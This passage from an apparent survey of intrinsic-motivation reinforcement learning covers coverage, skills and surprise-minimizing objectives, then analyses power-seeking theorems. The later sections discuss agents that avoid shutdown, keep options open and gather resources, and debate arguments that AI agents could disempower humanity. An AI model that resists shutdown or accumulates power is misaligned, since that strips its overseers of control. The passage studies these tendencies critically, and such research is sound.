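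*APS* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) combines coverage and skills in one reward. It estimates H(S) with the nearest-neighbour reward from APT, Liu and Abbeel's earlier method, and handles H(S | Z) with VISR, a skill method that rewards the agent for states whose features match its skill label. VISR assumes that a task reward is a weighted sum of state features. When a task arrives, the agent estimates the weights by linear regression and uses them as its skill label.

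Liu and Abbeel motivate the combination with two grids in which an agent must fetch a key to open a passage to its goal. The easier grid has one key and one passage, and the harder grid has two of each. Averaged over ten random seeds, VISR did better than APT in the easier grid, and APT did much better in the harder one. VISR's advantage probably came from adapting quickly to a new reward, but it rarely explored far enough in the harder grid.

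After pretraining and 100,000 steps of training on the game score, APS improved on the DrQ baseline by 106% on 26 Atari games. On the full set of 57 games, its median human-normalized score was three times that of DQN, a standard agent, after 10 million steps of training on the score.

### Measuring what pretraining is good for

*URLB* reported a less favourable result for the hybrid in October 2021. The benchmark pretrained eight methods for up to 2 million steps without a reward, then trained each method for 100,000 steps on a task, such as making a simulated walker run or a robot arm reach a corner. It scored agents relative to one trained on the task itself for 2 million steps, and used ten seeds per result.

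The best methods reached 40–70% of that reference score. APT and Proto-RL did best when agents received numerical states, and ICM did best when they learned from images. The three methods that use skills, including DIAYN and APS, did worse as a group, and none of them had the best average on any task. But for agents with numerical states, starting from random weights worked about as well as most kinds of pretraining. In half of the 18 comparisons of pretraining length, pretraining for longer did not help or made the results worse.

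These results do not settle whether coverage gives more control than skill learning. *URLB* measures how quickly an agent learns a new task when its networks start from the pretrained weights. This may suit skill-based agents poorly, because they should first choose the right skill. *URLB* leaves out a test of whether agents can reach given goals without further training, because only agents that take a goal as input could take part.

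The benchmark is now five years old, and newer comparisons mostly measure other things. The 2026 tests of C-TeC and ROVER measure coverage and adaptation. *SUN* trains its agent to reach particular goal states, so it comes closer to testing control.

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, tested whether coverage carries over to unfamiliar levels of video games. They trained agents on 200 automatically generated levels, then tested them on new ones. Some agents maximized the game score. Others had a memory and maximized the state entropy of each episode, estimated from nearest neighbours. The table gives the drop in each agent's own training objective from the training levels to the new ones.

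| Game | Agents trained for coverage | Agents trained for the game score |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

Zisselman and colleagues suggest that an agent can memorize the route to a reward, while exploring well is harder to memorize and works in any maze. They checked that the Maze agent's coverage was close to that of a hand-written wall-following rule.

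The Maze agent nevertheless played the game poorly. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent visited every other reachable state and avoided the goal, though it could easily have entered it. To use this behaviour, Zisselman and colleagues trained a group of agents for the game score. In a new level, the combined agent takes an action when most of the group agree on it, and otherwise follows the exploring policy until they agree again. Its success rate in new mazes was 83%, compared with 66% for the best earlier method. Coverage improved performance here because another component decided when to stop exploring.

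### A test with chosen targets

A direct test of control would ask the trained agent to reach particular states and report its success rate beside its coverage.

1. Choose the targets before looking at what the agent visited. Drawing them from its own recorded data would leave out the places it missed. If there are too many reachable states to test, take a random sample and include some that are hard to reach.
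2. Find out how reliably any agent could reach each target. In a small world, exact planning gives this number. In a larger one, a separate agent that earns a reward only at the target gives a lower estimate.
3. Give the trained agent the target. A goal-reaching agent takes it as input, and a skill-based agent picks the skill most likely to lead there. A plain coverage policy has no input for a target, so it should be tested as it is and again after a fixed amount of planning or training on its own recorded data. Every method needs the same allowance.
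4. Repeat each request many times. With 100 runs per target, the standard error of a success rate is at most 5 percentage points.

Success must mean being in the target state at a time fixed in advance, or when the agent signals that it has arrived. If passing through the target were enough, the agent that circles the eight-cell ring would succeed on every target within seven steps without responding to the requests. Another check is to request one state and score the run against a different one. An agent with control should then do much worse.

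The table shows the test results for the lever and the perfect panel when every room is requested equally often. The last agent has learned three of the buttons and presses one of them at random when asked for any other room.

| Agent | Effective number of rooms | Success rate | Best possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls the lever | 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Presses the panel's buttons at random | 8 | 12.5% | 100% |
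| Presses the button for the requested room | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Has learned three of the eight buttons | 3 | 37.5% | 100% |

The two agents in the top rows have the same coverage, and their success rates are the same for different reasons. The lever allows no control, while the agent at the panel has not learned to use the control the panel allows. Comparing an agent's success rate with the best possible rate shows which problem it has.

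The success rate also gives a lower limit on the mutual information between requests and outcomes. If N targets are equally likely and the agent fails with probability e, an inequality due to Robert Fano gives

I(S; Z) ≥ log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂(N − 1),

with h in bits. With eight targets, a success rate of 90% guarantees at least 2.25 bits, and a rate of 12.5% guarantees nothing. The limit applies to empowerment too, if empowerment allows the agent to react to what it sees on the way.

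Averaging over targets can hide the failure that matters. In the three-state world, the entropy-maximizing policy reaches each end state in half of its runs. The best possible rates are 100% for the state that TEST leads to and 50% for the other, so the policy falls short only on the first. Its average of 50%, against a best possible 75%, looks like a moderate weakness on both targets. The separate results show that the agent never uses TEST, the only action with a certain outcome.

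## Minimizing surprise instead of maximizing entropy

In the three-state world, an agent that minimized state entropy would use TEST every time. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents on this objective by rewarding them for reaching states that resemble those they had already seen in the current episode. In environments that change on their own, the agents learned to play Tetris, dodge fireballs and keep a simulated robot from falling without a task reward.

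### A reward for familiar states

SMiRL, short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, keeps a running model of the states in the current episode. The model has parameters θ and gives each state s a probability p_θ(s). The reward for reaching s is

r = ln p_θ(s),

which is the surprise of s with its sign reversed. Training repeats these steps:

1. At the start of an episode, the agent clears the model's record and observes the starting state.
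2. The policy chooses an action from the current state, the parameters θ and the step number t.
3. The environment moves to the next state, and the agent receives the reward, computed with the old θ.
4. The agent adds the new state to the record and refits θ. It then returns to step 2 until the episode ends.
5. After collecting enough experience, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the policy.

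In Tetris, the model holds one number for each cell of the board, the share of the episode's frames in which that cell was full. If a cell has been full in 10% of frames, it contributes −0.11 to the reward when it is empty and −2.30 when it is full. If it has been full in 90% of frames, the two values swap. The same board can therefore earn very different rewards, and a policy that saw only the board could not predict which.

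Including θ in the policy's input supplies the missing history. The step number t determines how much the next state will change the model, since a new frame has a weight of 1/10 after nine frames and 1/500 after 499. With θ and t included in the state, the reward rule stays fixed and the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. The agent can also plan ahead, for example by accepting a few surprising frames to reach states that will soon be familiar.

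The reward measures variety within one episode. For example, an agent might toss a coin at the start of each episode to choose between two quiet rooms, then stay in the room it chose. It soon has almost no surprise, even though its states vary across episodes. Berseth and colleagues present the total surprise as an upper bound on the entropy of the state distribution at each step, but the bound fails here because the model and the next state depend on the same coin toss.

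### Worlds that change by themselves

Berseth and colleagues call an environment stable if the agent stays within a narrow range of states unless it acts with some purpose. In an unstable environment, new and disruptive events happen whatever the agent does. An agent that minimizes surprise therefore has to act to keep surprise low, whereas one that seeks novelty can find it by watching.

Their example is a robot that builds a shelter against changing weather. Suppose the robot sees one of eight kinds of weather at random at each step outside, and always the same view inside a shelter. If it stays outside, its effective number of states is about 8. If it spends the first five steps of a 100-step episode building, each in a state that it sees only once, and the other 95 steps inside, the number is 1.3. A shelter that takes 50 steps to build would raise the number to 14 in an episode of 100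 steps, but lower it to 1.5 in one of 1,000 steps. Whether building lowers the effective number of states therefore depends on how long the robot can expect to use the shelter.

To measure instability, Berseth and colleagues compare SMiRL with a random policy and with random network distillation (RND), which seeks novelty. The relative entropy gap is the sum of two differences, RND's entropy minus the random policy's and SMiRL's entropy minus the random policy's. The second is usually negative. A negative gap means that, relative to the random policy, there is more entropy to remove than to add. The table gives some of their estimates, from three seeds.

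| Environment | RND minus random | SMiRL minus random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend the Line (Doom) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

The gap is a rough guide to a game's stability. SMiRL removed more than twice as much entropy in Gravitar as in Tetris, yet Gravitar counts as the more stable game because RND added even more than SMiRL removed. With a weaker novelty-seeking method, Gravitar would have looked unstable.

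### Tetris, Doom and a robot on a ledge

The Tetris experiment used a small 4-by-10 board and three-square pieces. After 3,000 training epochs, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly, with no deaths, and matched an agent trained on the game's own penalty for dying. Agents trained with RND or ICM, the prediction-error method described earlier, created increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores fell. In two Doom scenarios, SMiRL agents learned to avoid fireballs, while the novelty-seeking agents again got worse over time. Both the Tetris and Doom results are averaged over six seeds.

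The robot experiments used 12 seeds and a simulated two-legged humanoid. In one, the humanoid began sliding towards a cliff, and the SMiRL agent learned to brace itself against the ground at the edge. In another, it stood on a narrow pedestal while random forces pushed it and boxes flew at it, and it learned to stay on. Novelty-seeking agents jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal, since falling produces many different poses.

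On a treadmill, SMiRL alone reduced falls but produced a good walking gait only with an added novelty bonus. In a maze with pursuing enemies, SMiRL alone did not explore enough to find the safe room. With a bonus for rarely visited locations, the agent learned to search for the doors, which raised its surprise early in the episode and lowered it later. The two objectives can work together because the novelty bonus compares a state with all past experience, while SMiRL compares it only with the current episode.

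During training in Doom, the agents learned to end the episode as soon as possible, which returned them to a similar starting state, so the team made them invulnerable. In Tetris, an agent could lower its entropy by quickly stacking pieces into one tower and losing. To prevent this, the team cleared the board after each loss and let the episode continue. With a discrete model such as the one for Tetris, the reward is never positive, so ending the episode also ends the penalties. The maximum-occupancy agents of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues instead have an incentive to stay alive, because death leaves them with no further paths to occupy.

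### The dark room

In a stable world, an agent can minimize surprise by finding a place where nothing happens and staying there. In the eight-cell ring, the best surprise minimizer pushes against the wall forever. Researchers call this the dark-room problem. It began as an objection to the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that living things act to keep their long-run surprise low. Critics ask why, if that were true, anyone would leave a dark, quiet room.

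*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) describes Friston and colleagues as answering the dark-room objection with "phenotypic priors", the expectations built into a kind of creature. If an animal's model gives being fed a fixed probability of 0.99, then being fed has a surprise of 0.01 nats and hunger has a surprise of 4.6 nats, so a dark room without food is very surprising.

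This reply works, but it reintroduces a task. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) points out that any objective can be written as surprise minimization by treating its best outcomes as the agent's preferences. Berseth and colleagues did this deliberately. They filled the model's record with example Tetris boards before the episode began, and the agent then built box and checkerboard patterns like those in the examples. An agent with no task has no such preferences, so the reply does not apply to it.

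*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) suggests that humans may have evolved to leave dark rooms because leaving helped them survive. It adds that any agent that maximizes an internal reward faces a similar problem, since it will try to stay in whatever state gives it the most reward.

Berseth and colleagues instead limit SMiRL to unstable environments. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a related test, not yet tried, in which scarce resources such as energy make otherwise stable habits unsustainable. Scarcity alone may not be enough. If a starved agent stays in the same state until the episode ends, its future is perfectly predictable. The designers would have to make starvation surprising or penalize it, which again means deciding what the agent should prefer.

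### IC2: uncertainty about things out of sight

An agent can minimize surprise by staying in a quiet part of an unstable environment. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) built a grid with an empty room and a busy room, where particles move until the agent "tags" them, which stops them permanently. The agent sees only a small area around itself. A SMiRL agent trained on these observations often stayed in the empty room and left the particles moving.

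Intrinsic Control by Information Capture (IC2) trains a model that maintains a belief about the whole environment, including objects out of view. Hiding from a particle therefore doesn't remove the agent's uncertainty about it, but tagging the particle makes its future position predictable. A separate exploration policy gathers data that the model predicts poorly, because the agent has no reason to control objects missing from its model.

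If q_t is the current belief and q̄ is the average of the episode's beliefs so far, the reward is

r = −KL(q_t ‖ q̄).

The agent does best when its current belief resembles its earlier ones. Rhinehart and colleagues compared this objective with other rewards in the two-room grid, a Doom arena with approaching monsters, and a 3D room with a bouncing box. They ran three seeds per method, with 50 test episodes each.

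| Reward | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| IC2 | Finds moving objects and stops or shoots them |
| Information gained about the current state | Keeps moving objects in view without interfering |
| SMiRL on observations | Hides from moving objects |
| Estimated empowerment | Looks at objects somewhat more than a random policy in two of the three environments, but does not control them |

The information-seeking Doom agent turned until a monster was close and then kept it in view, much like the agents that watch a noisy television.

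IC2's formula has a weakness. If q̄ covers the whole episode, the average penalty is the entropy of the pooled beliefs minus the average entropy of the individual beliefs. An agent that holds the same uncertain belief throughout therefore has no penalty, just like one that knows that everything is still. In principle, the unsure agent could stay in the empty room and never look for the particles, which closely resembles the hallucination problem that Zamboni and colleagues found in entropy-maximizing agents. The trained IC2 agents did find the particles.

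### Adversarial Surprise: two policies in one body

In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021), two policies take turns controlling the same agent. The Control policy gets SMiRL's reward, computed from observations. The Explore policy gets the negative of that reward, so it does best by leaving the agent somewhere that Control cannot quickly make predictable. Only surprise in the second half of Control's turn counts, which gives Control time to take actions that are surprising at first.

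This arrangement penalizes staying in front of a noisy television or in a single dark room. If Explore ends its turn in front of the television, Control can walk away. If the agent always returns to the same dark room, Explore earns little and has to push the agent somewhere else. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the game achieves a limited form of coverage, in which every state lies within T steps of one that the agent visits, where T is the length of a turn. The proof assumes that each observation identifies the true state and that Control can reach a minimally noisy state from anywhere in exactly T steps.

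The experiments used grids with four rooms, some empty and some with randomly flashing lights. Adversarial Surprise agents visited all the rooms during training, and more rooms per episode than agents trained with RND or SMiRL. In a two-room version, the Control policy first learned to go to the dark room. The Explore policy then learned to return to the noisy room and stand as far as possible from the door. In response, Control learned to shut the agent inside the dark room before Explore's turn.

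Fickinger and colleagues also trained agents on four Atari games without the score, and Adversarial Surprise outscored all the other methods in three of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the figure's caption gives five seeds but, according to the appendix, the team ran six and compared the best three. Selecting the best runs hides unstable training, which Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, identify as a weakness of such adversarial methods.

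### Choosing a direction with a bandit

Hugessen and colleagues use one policy and choose before each episode whether to reward or penalize surprise. A multi-armed bandit makes the choice. This is an algorithm that picks repeatedly from a few options, trying each one enough to learn which works best. Its feedback after an episode is

f = |H − H_random| / |H_random|,

where H is the entropy of the episode's states and H_random is the average for a random policy. If a random policy has an entropy of 10, a minimizing episode with entropy 4 scores 0.6 and a maximizing episode with entropy 12 scores 0.2, so the bandit will come to favour minimizing. The idea is that a large difference from random behaviour, in either direction, shows that the agent controls the entropy it experiences.

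With five seeds per environment, the agent learned to maximize surprise in a static maze, where it found the exit, and to minimize surprise in Tetris, where it survived as long as agents trained on the task. In a large field with randomly moving butterflies, it learned to minimize surprise by catching them, and caught more than half.

The butterflies also show the method's main failure. When there are many butterflies, a random agent catches most of them by chance, so catching the rest changes the entropy very little. Avoiding them changes it more, so the bandit chooses to maximize surprise and the agent learns not to catch them. In simplified versions of Seaquest and Space Invaders, an agent trained on the score had about the same entropy as a random one, so neither minimizing nor maximizing surprise led to good play.

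Results for surprise minimization also depend on the set-up. Of the games Fickinger and colleagues tested, SMiRL did best in Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. They attribute this to the game being calm when no car hits the agent. But the surprise minimizer that Hugessen and colleagues tested scored zero in the Atari version of Freeway. The two teams used different learning algorithms and processed the images differently.

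### One reward for both directions

Furutanpey and Dustdar argue against switching altogether, because each switch changes the reward that the agent is trying to learn. Their method, PRIME, uses a single objective from July 2026:

U = (information gained about how the environment works) − λ · (unavoidable randomness of the next state).

An agent facing a television that shows 100 pictures at random first gains information about it. Once the agent has learned that the pictures are random, the first term is zero and the second subtracts λ ln 100, or about 4.6λ, so the agent does better to minimize surprise by leaving.

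The dark-room problem returns once the world is fully learned. A dark room then scores zero, and so does a corridor in which every step is predictable, so the objective gives no reason to prefer the corridor. In practice, PRIME estimates information gain from visit counts, because the signal the theory suggests, disagreement among its networks, was around 10⁻⁷. Furutanpey and Dustdar test the idea on small versions of the maze and butterfly grids of Hugessen and colleagues, and leave a detailed comparison with other methods to later work.

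### What order-keeping agents protect and block

Holding a state steady can take a lot of control that a coverage score would miss. Suppose a robot is pushed in one of eight equally likely directions at every step, and only the matching counter-move cancels the push. To stay in place, the robot must use all eight counter-moves equally often, so its actions have an entropy of ln 8 while its effective number of positions is 1. The success rates proposed in the previous section would give it full credit for reaching its own position and no credit for any other. A robot that is never pushed would get the same scores by staying still, even if it couldn't cancel any of the pushes.

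Surprise minimizers protect whatever is likely under their model and block whatever disturbs it. In the experiments, they cleared blocks, shot monsters and froze a bouncing box. IC2's opening illustration shows an agent that chops down a tree, builds a fence around a wandering goat, and then builds a house. By contrast, the maximum-occupancy agent that valued unpredictable outcomes almost always left the pet's fence open. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several IC2 robots in one place would probably learn to trap or disable each other. Such an agent might also trap or destroy living things unless it expected cooperation to reduce its future uncertainty more.

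Surprise can also come from people. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, simulated an agent that sets energy prices for office workers, and added SMiRL's reward to its main goal of cutting costs. The agent learned in about half as many steps, and the workers' energy use varied less from day to day. But the agent reduced this variation by pushing demand into a spike just before the expensive hours, which would be bad for the grid on a large scale. With a weight of 0.25 or more on the SMiRL reward, the agent was worse at cutting costs than it was without that reward.

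A shelter counts as resource gathering if it lets the agent survive or do things it otherwise could not. The locked dark room does not count, because the agent can reach fewer states from there. The agent still gains a different kind of power over its surroundings, because it has stopped other things from changing them. Rhinehart and colleagues compare IC2 to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that gains the ability to do work by sorting gas molecules. They expect order-keeping agents to build up a similar store of potential, but describe the analogy as informal.

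The two drives differ most in what happens after the shelter is finished. Suppose the shelter takes five building stages, which the agent can also reverse, and the state records the weather outside. There are then 22 states: eight outdoors without the shelter, eight outdoors with it, five building stages and one inside. An agent that divided its time evenly among them would be indoors 4.5% of the time and would keep taking the shelter down. A surprise minimizer would stay inside and resist being removed, but once its surroundings were quiet, it would have no reason to build a second shelter.

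## Why a coverage-seeking agent might gather resources, and how much

As with the shelter in the previous section, state entropy gives an agent a reason to get keys, tools and stocks of material, but only for as long as it takes to visit the states it can't reach without them.

### From coverage to acquisition

The argument that coverage leads to resource gathering has three premises, and each can fail.

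1. The agent needs the resource to enter some states. This fails if the resource opens nothing, or if the designers' chosen features leave out whatever it opens. If the features include the agent's inventory, though, holding even a useless item counts as a new state.
2. The agent can learn to get the resource. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, describe a failure in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN agents never leave the first room, so no reward from outside it can affect what they learn.
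3. Entering the new states adds more entropy than getting the resource costs. This fails if getting it takes too long.

If all three hold, a policy with the highest possible state entropy gets the resource.

For example, suppose an agent can move among 10 states, and digging up a key would let it visit 30 more. While digging, it stays in one additional state. In a 100-step episode, an agent that digs for 20 steps and divides the rest evenly among the 40 states has an effective number of states of 32, compared with 11 for an agent that never finishes digging. If digging takes 54 steps or more, the agent's effective number of states is higher without the key. An agent that exactly maximizes entropy over many episodes would still dig in some of them, because it visits every reachable state, even if only rarely.

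### How long the agent keeps the key

Now suppose the agent can pick up the key or put it down in a single step. It can also move in one step between any two of the 10 states without the key, or between any two of the 30 with it. If every step counts equally, the best policy is to cycle through all 40 states, picking up the key once and putting it down once per cycle, so the agent holds the key 75% of the time.

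An agent that maximizes its one-step empowerment would never put the key down. It can reach 31 different next states with the key and 11 without it, so its empowerment is ln 31 = 3.43 nats with the key and ln 11 = 2.40 nats without it. The preference for keeping the key disappears with two-step empowerment, because the agent can reach all 40 states in two steps whether or not it starts with the key.

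If the state records where the key is lying, the agent holds the key for a smaller share of the time, as in the ring of eight cells. With 10 places to leave the key, there are 100 states without it in hand and 30 with it, so an agent that spreads its time evenly over the states holds the key 23% of the time.

An agent that can hold 0 to 9 units of a resource and visits every level equally often holds 4.5 units on average and has a full stock 10% of the time. By contrast, an agent that maximizes its options would hold all nine units if each one gave it one more thing it could buy. If each unit instead opens a new place, so that an agent with k units can be in any of k + 1 places, there are 55 states. Visiting all 55 equally often gives an average stock of 6 units and a full stock 18% of the time.

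If the agent cannot put the key down, the answer depends on how the designers count visits.

| Rule for the key | How visits count | Best policy | Effective number of states | Time with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can put it down | Endless run | Circuit of all 40 states | 40 | 75% |
| The agent must keep it | One endless run | Take the key | 30 | 100% |
| The agent must keep it | Many endless runs | Take the key in three runs out of four | 40 | 75% |
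| The agent must keep it | Many runs, γ = 0.99 | Take the key with a 3% chance at each step | 40 | 75% |

In an endless run, a memoryless policy that keeps returning to all 10 states and has any chance of taking the key will eventually take it for good. It must therefore choose between covering 10 states and covering 30, and 30 gives the higher entropy. (Over many runs, it could also cover 39 by choosing at random in its starting state whether to go for the key, then never returning there.) A mixture of the kind that Hazan and colleagues use avoids this choice, because the agent decides before each run whether to take the key. With discounting, a memoryless policy can match the mixture by taking the key after about 33 steps on average. It still takes the key in every run, but the later steps count for little.

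### Staying alive

Suppose we add a permanent death state to the world with the key and set γ = 0.99. An agent that never dies can have an effective number of states of 40. An agent with a 10% chance of dying at every step spends 91% of its discounted time dead, and its effective number is 1.9. An agent maximizing state entropy therefore has a strong incentive to avoid early death.

But it does not rule out death. The dead state counts as one more state, so the best policy spends 1/41 of its time there, which raises its effective number of states from 40 to 41.

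Death reduces coverage much less if the environment then returns the agent to its starting state. With the same 10% chance of dying at each step, the effective number of states is about 37, because the only effect is that the agent visits the starting state too often. Resets reduce coverage more when states are many steps from the start, as on the 100-state line described earlier.

The way a training algorithm handles the end of an episode can change this incentive. To judge a step, many algorithms add its reward to γ times the estimated value of the next state. After a death, designers have several options:

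- They can set the value of the next state to zero. With an intrinsic reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, an agent that dies gives up future rewards worth 99.
- They can treat the reset as an ordinary move to the starting state. If the agent was heading for a state worth 100 and the starting state is worth 95, dying costs it about 5.
- They can keep recording the dead state until a fixed episode length runs out. The copies are identical, so a nearest-neighbour reward for them falls to zero.

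If the value after death is zero, the sign of the reward also matters. Adding 1 to every reward does not change the best policy in an endless run, but it gives an agent that can die a reason to live longer. The nearest-neighbour reward ln(1 + R) is never negative, so it favours long episodes, while SMiRL's rewards in Tetris are never positive and favour short ones. A trained agent may therefore survive or die because of how its designers handled episode ends, regardless of what its coverage objective favours.

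### Theorems about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives a more general reason to expect agents to keep options open. The paper considers environments with a finite number of states, and rewards that give each state a fixed number. It defines the power of a state by averaging over a distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

V\*(s) is the highest discounted reward the agent can expect when it starts from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer influence the state it is in, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in any of n states, including its own, has a power of n/(n + 1), which is 0.91 for 10 states and 0.97 for 30.

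The theorems count reward functions, which Turner and Tadepalli illustrate with a Pac-Man game that has three possible outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. Suppose a reward function gives these outcomes values of 10, 5 and 0. The values can be assigned in six ways. Death is best in two of them, and a fruit is best in the other four. Pac-Man can reach a fruit only by staying alive.

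More generally, suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the options in one part include a copy of those in the other. Then, for any reward function, at least as many shuffles of its rewards make it optimal to enter the larger part as make it optimal to enter the smaller one. A related result is that, for most reward functions, agents that maximize long-run average reward avoid any particular terminal state, such as being shut down, if they could settle elsewhere.

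The paper also shows limits to this tendency. In one example, an action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the alternative leads to a state with power 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and two states can reach each other in one step, their powers differ by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, holding a key that the agent can pick up or drop in one step therefore changes its power by at most 0.01.

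### Why the theorems do not carry over to state entropy

The theorems assume that a state's reward stays the same however often the agent visits it, but under state entropy the reward falls as the agent spends more time there. Suppose an agent in the 40-state world has held the key 90% of the time, spread evenly over the 30 states with the key. It has spent 3% of its time in each of those states, so each gives a reward of −ln 0.03 = 3.5. It has spent 1% of its time in each state without the key, and those give 4.6, so the agent now gets more reward for putting the key down.

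With a fixed reward, alternating between two states is never strictly better than staying in the better one, so the theorems can omit policies that alternate. Under state entropy, however, alternating doubles the effective number of states visited compared with staying in one.

In the 40-state world, suppose the agent can stay in any state and a reward function gives each state an independent random value. A patient agent goes to the most valuable state and stays there. That state requires the key for 75% of reward functions, so the agent keeps the key forever in those cases and has no lasting use for it in the others. A coverage-seeking agent instead has the key 75% of the time.

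Relabelling the states also leaves state entropy unchanged, so there is only one objective and no set of shuffled versions among which to count a majority. Turner and Tadepalli extend the theorems beyond optimal agents to any retargetable decision procedure, meaning that shuffling its parameters can switch its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. Their definition also covers procedures that ignore their parameters but always favour the larger set. An entropy maximizer that takes an irreversible key in three runs out of four meets the definition in this trivial way, but we had to compute its behaviour to know that, so we learn nothing new from the theorem.

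Shuffling becomes meaningful if the designers give the agent a target distribution to match, another objective that Hazan and colleagues propose. If the target puts nearly all its weight on one state, the agent needs the key for 30 of the 40 possible choices.

If an agent with the key can still do everything it could do without it, then having the key cannot lower the highest entropy it can achieve. The same holds for any objective, since adding options never makes the best one worse. This explains why a coverage-seeking agent would accept a free key, but not how long it would hold it.

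### Objections and replies

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the use of these theorems to argue that AI agents will disempower humanity. He objects that avoiding shutdown is different from seizing resources. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* only conjectures that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense when γ is close to 1. Thorstad also reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that highly capable agents may tend to preserve options, but argues that disempowering people could close options off because it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

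Thorstad also objects with an example he calls Dreamland, in which the shutdown state is replaced by a large network of harmless states, such as ones where the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers could remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. One might reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states are all much alike. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but he points out that it abandons the state counting that the theorems rely on.

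Dreamland follows directly from seeking coverage. If the network has 1,000 states and γ is close enough to 1, the best policy spends about 96% of its time in the network and hardly uses the key. If the designers' features merge the whole network into one state, that share drops to 1/41, or 2.4%. Whether the agent gathers resources or stays in Dreamland therefore depends on the features.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own reward function, not on shuffled versions of it. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most shuffles of its values would have made it resist. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* partly anticipates this. It recommends expecting power-seeking from an arbitrary reward function only in the absence of other information. It also accepts that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but adds that rewards without bad side effects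 may be hard to find. The objection is weaker against predictions about coverage, because the designers know the objective exactly and can calculate which behaviour scores highest on it.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original claim without relying on rewards that add up over time. It considers agents that maximize expected utility over final outcomes, with utilities drawn at random without favouring any outcome. If one choice gives an agent every probability distribution over outcomes that another does, plus some extra ones, the agent is more likely to take the first choice. If that choice extends the possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it and will even accept some risk to do so.

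Tarsney argues that survival fits this description, because a dead agent has only one distribution left, and that free information fits it too. He is more cautious about money, energy and computing power, because treating them as useful for every possible goal requires considerable idealization. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and his definitions of power often cannot rank these choices. He expects the definitions to predict more about agents with a chance of near-absolute power.

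State entropy over many runs also falls outside Tarsney's framework, because an entropy maximizer often strictly prefers randomizing between two outcomes to taking the better one, which an expected-utility maximizer never does. For example, it may take the permanent key in only three runs out of four. The average entropy of single episodes does fit the framework if we treat each complete episode as an outcome. But it is then one known utility function, and results about random utility functions do not determine what it favours.

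### Predictions that separate the agents

Varying the number of states that need the key would distinguish coverage from empowerment. The table assumes 10 states that don't need the key, reversible one-step moves, a quiet world and an agent that starts without the key.

| States that need the key | Time with the key: state entropy | One-step empowerment | Surprise minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
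| 5 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | No preference | 0% |
| 30 | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| 90 | 90% | 100% | 0% |

Under state entropy, the share rises gradually as the key opens more states. Under one-step empowerment, it jumps from 0% to 100% once the key opens more than 10 states. A surprise minimizer stays where it is, but would take and keep the key if doing so let it lock out a source of disturbance.

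After gathering everything, an empowerment-seeking agent should stop in a well-supplied position, while a coverage-seeking agent should keep using up its resources and starting again. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (October 2026), an empowerment-seeking four-legged robot similarly walked to the central area of a simulated arena and stayed there. A coverage-seeking robot should spread its time over the whole arena, including the corners.

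Another test would let agents gather fuel for two machines, the lever that sends them to one of eight rooms at random and the panel with a reliable button for each room. A coverage-seeking agent should gather fuel for either, since both let it spread its visits evenly over the rooms. An empowerment-seeking agent should gather fuel only for the panel, because the lever gives it no control over which room it reaches. A surprise minimizer in a quiet room should not gather fuel for either machine.

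These tests need a trained policy that no longer changes, because an agent that is still learning may collect items just by trying things out. They should record how long the agent holds an item as well as how often it picks one up, since a coverage-seeking agent may pick items up constantly. The objective must not already reward holding things. *Scaling Empowered Agents*, for example, defines empowerment over the agent's inventory in its Crafter experiments, which builds some of the gathering into the objective.

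## Evidence on resource and tool gathering in Crafter, Minecraft and Atari

The prediction in the previous section was that a coverage-seeking agent would obtain the resources it needs to reach new states, then use them up or put them down. Experiments so far test this only indirectly. In games with resources, most agents trained without a task reward maximize novelty, information or control, not state entropy. Most studies also record only whether an agent ever obtained an item, so we can't tell whether it kept or soon used the item.

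### Crafter and its 22 achievements

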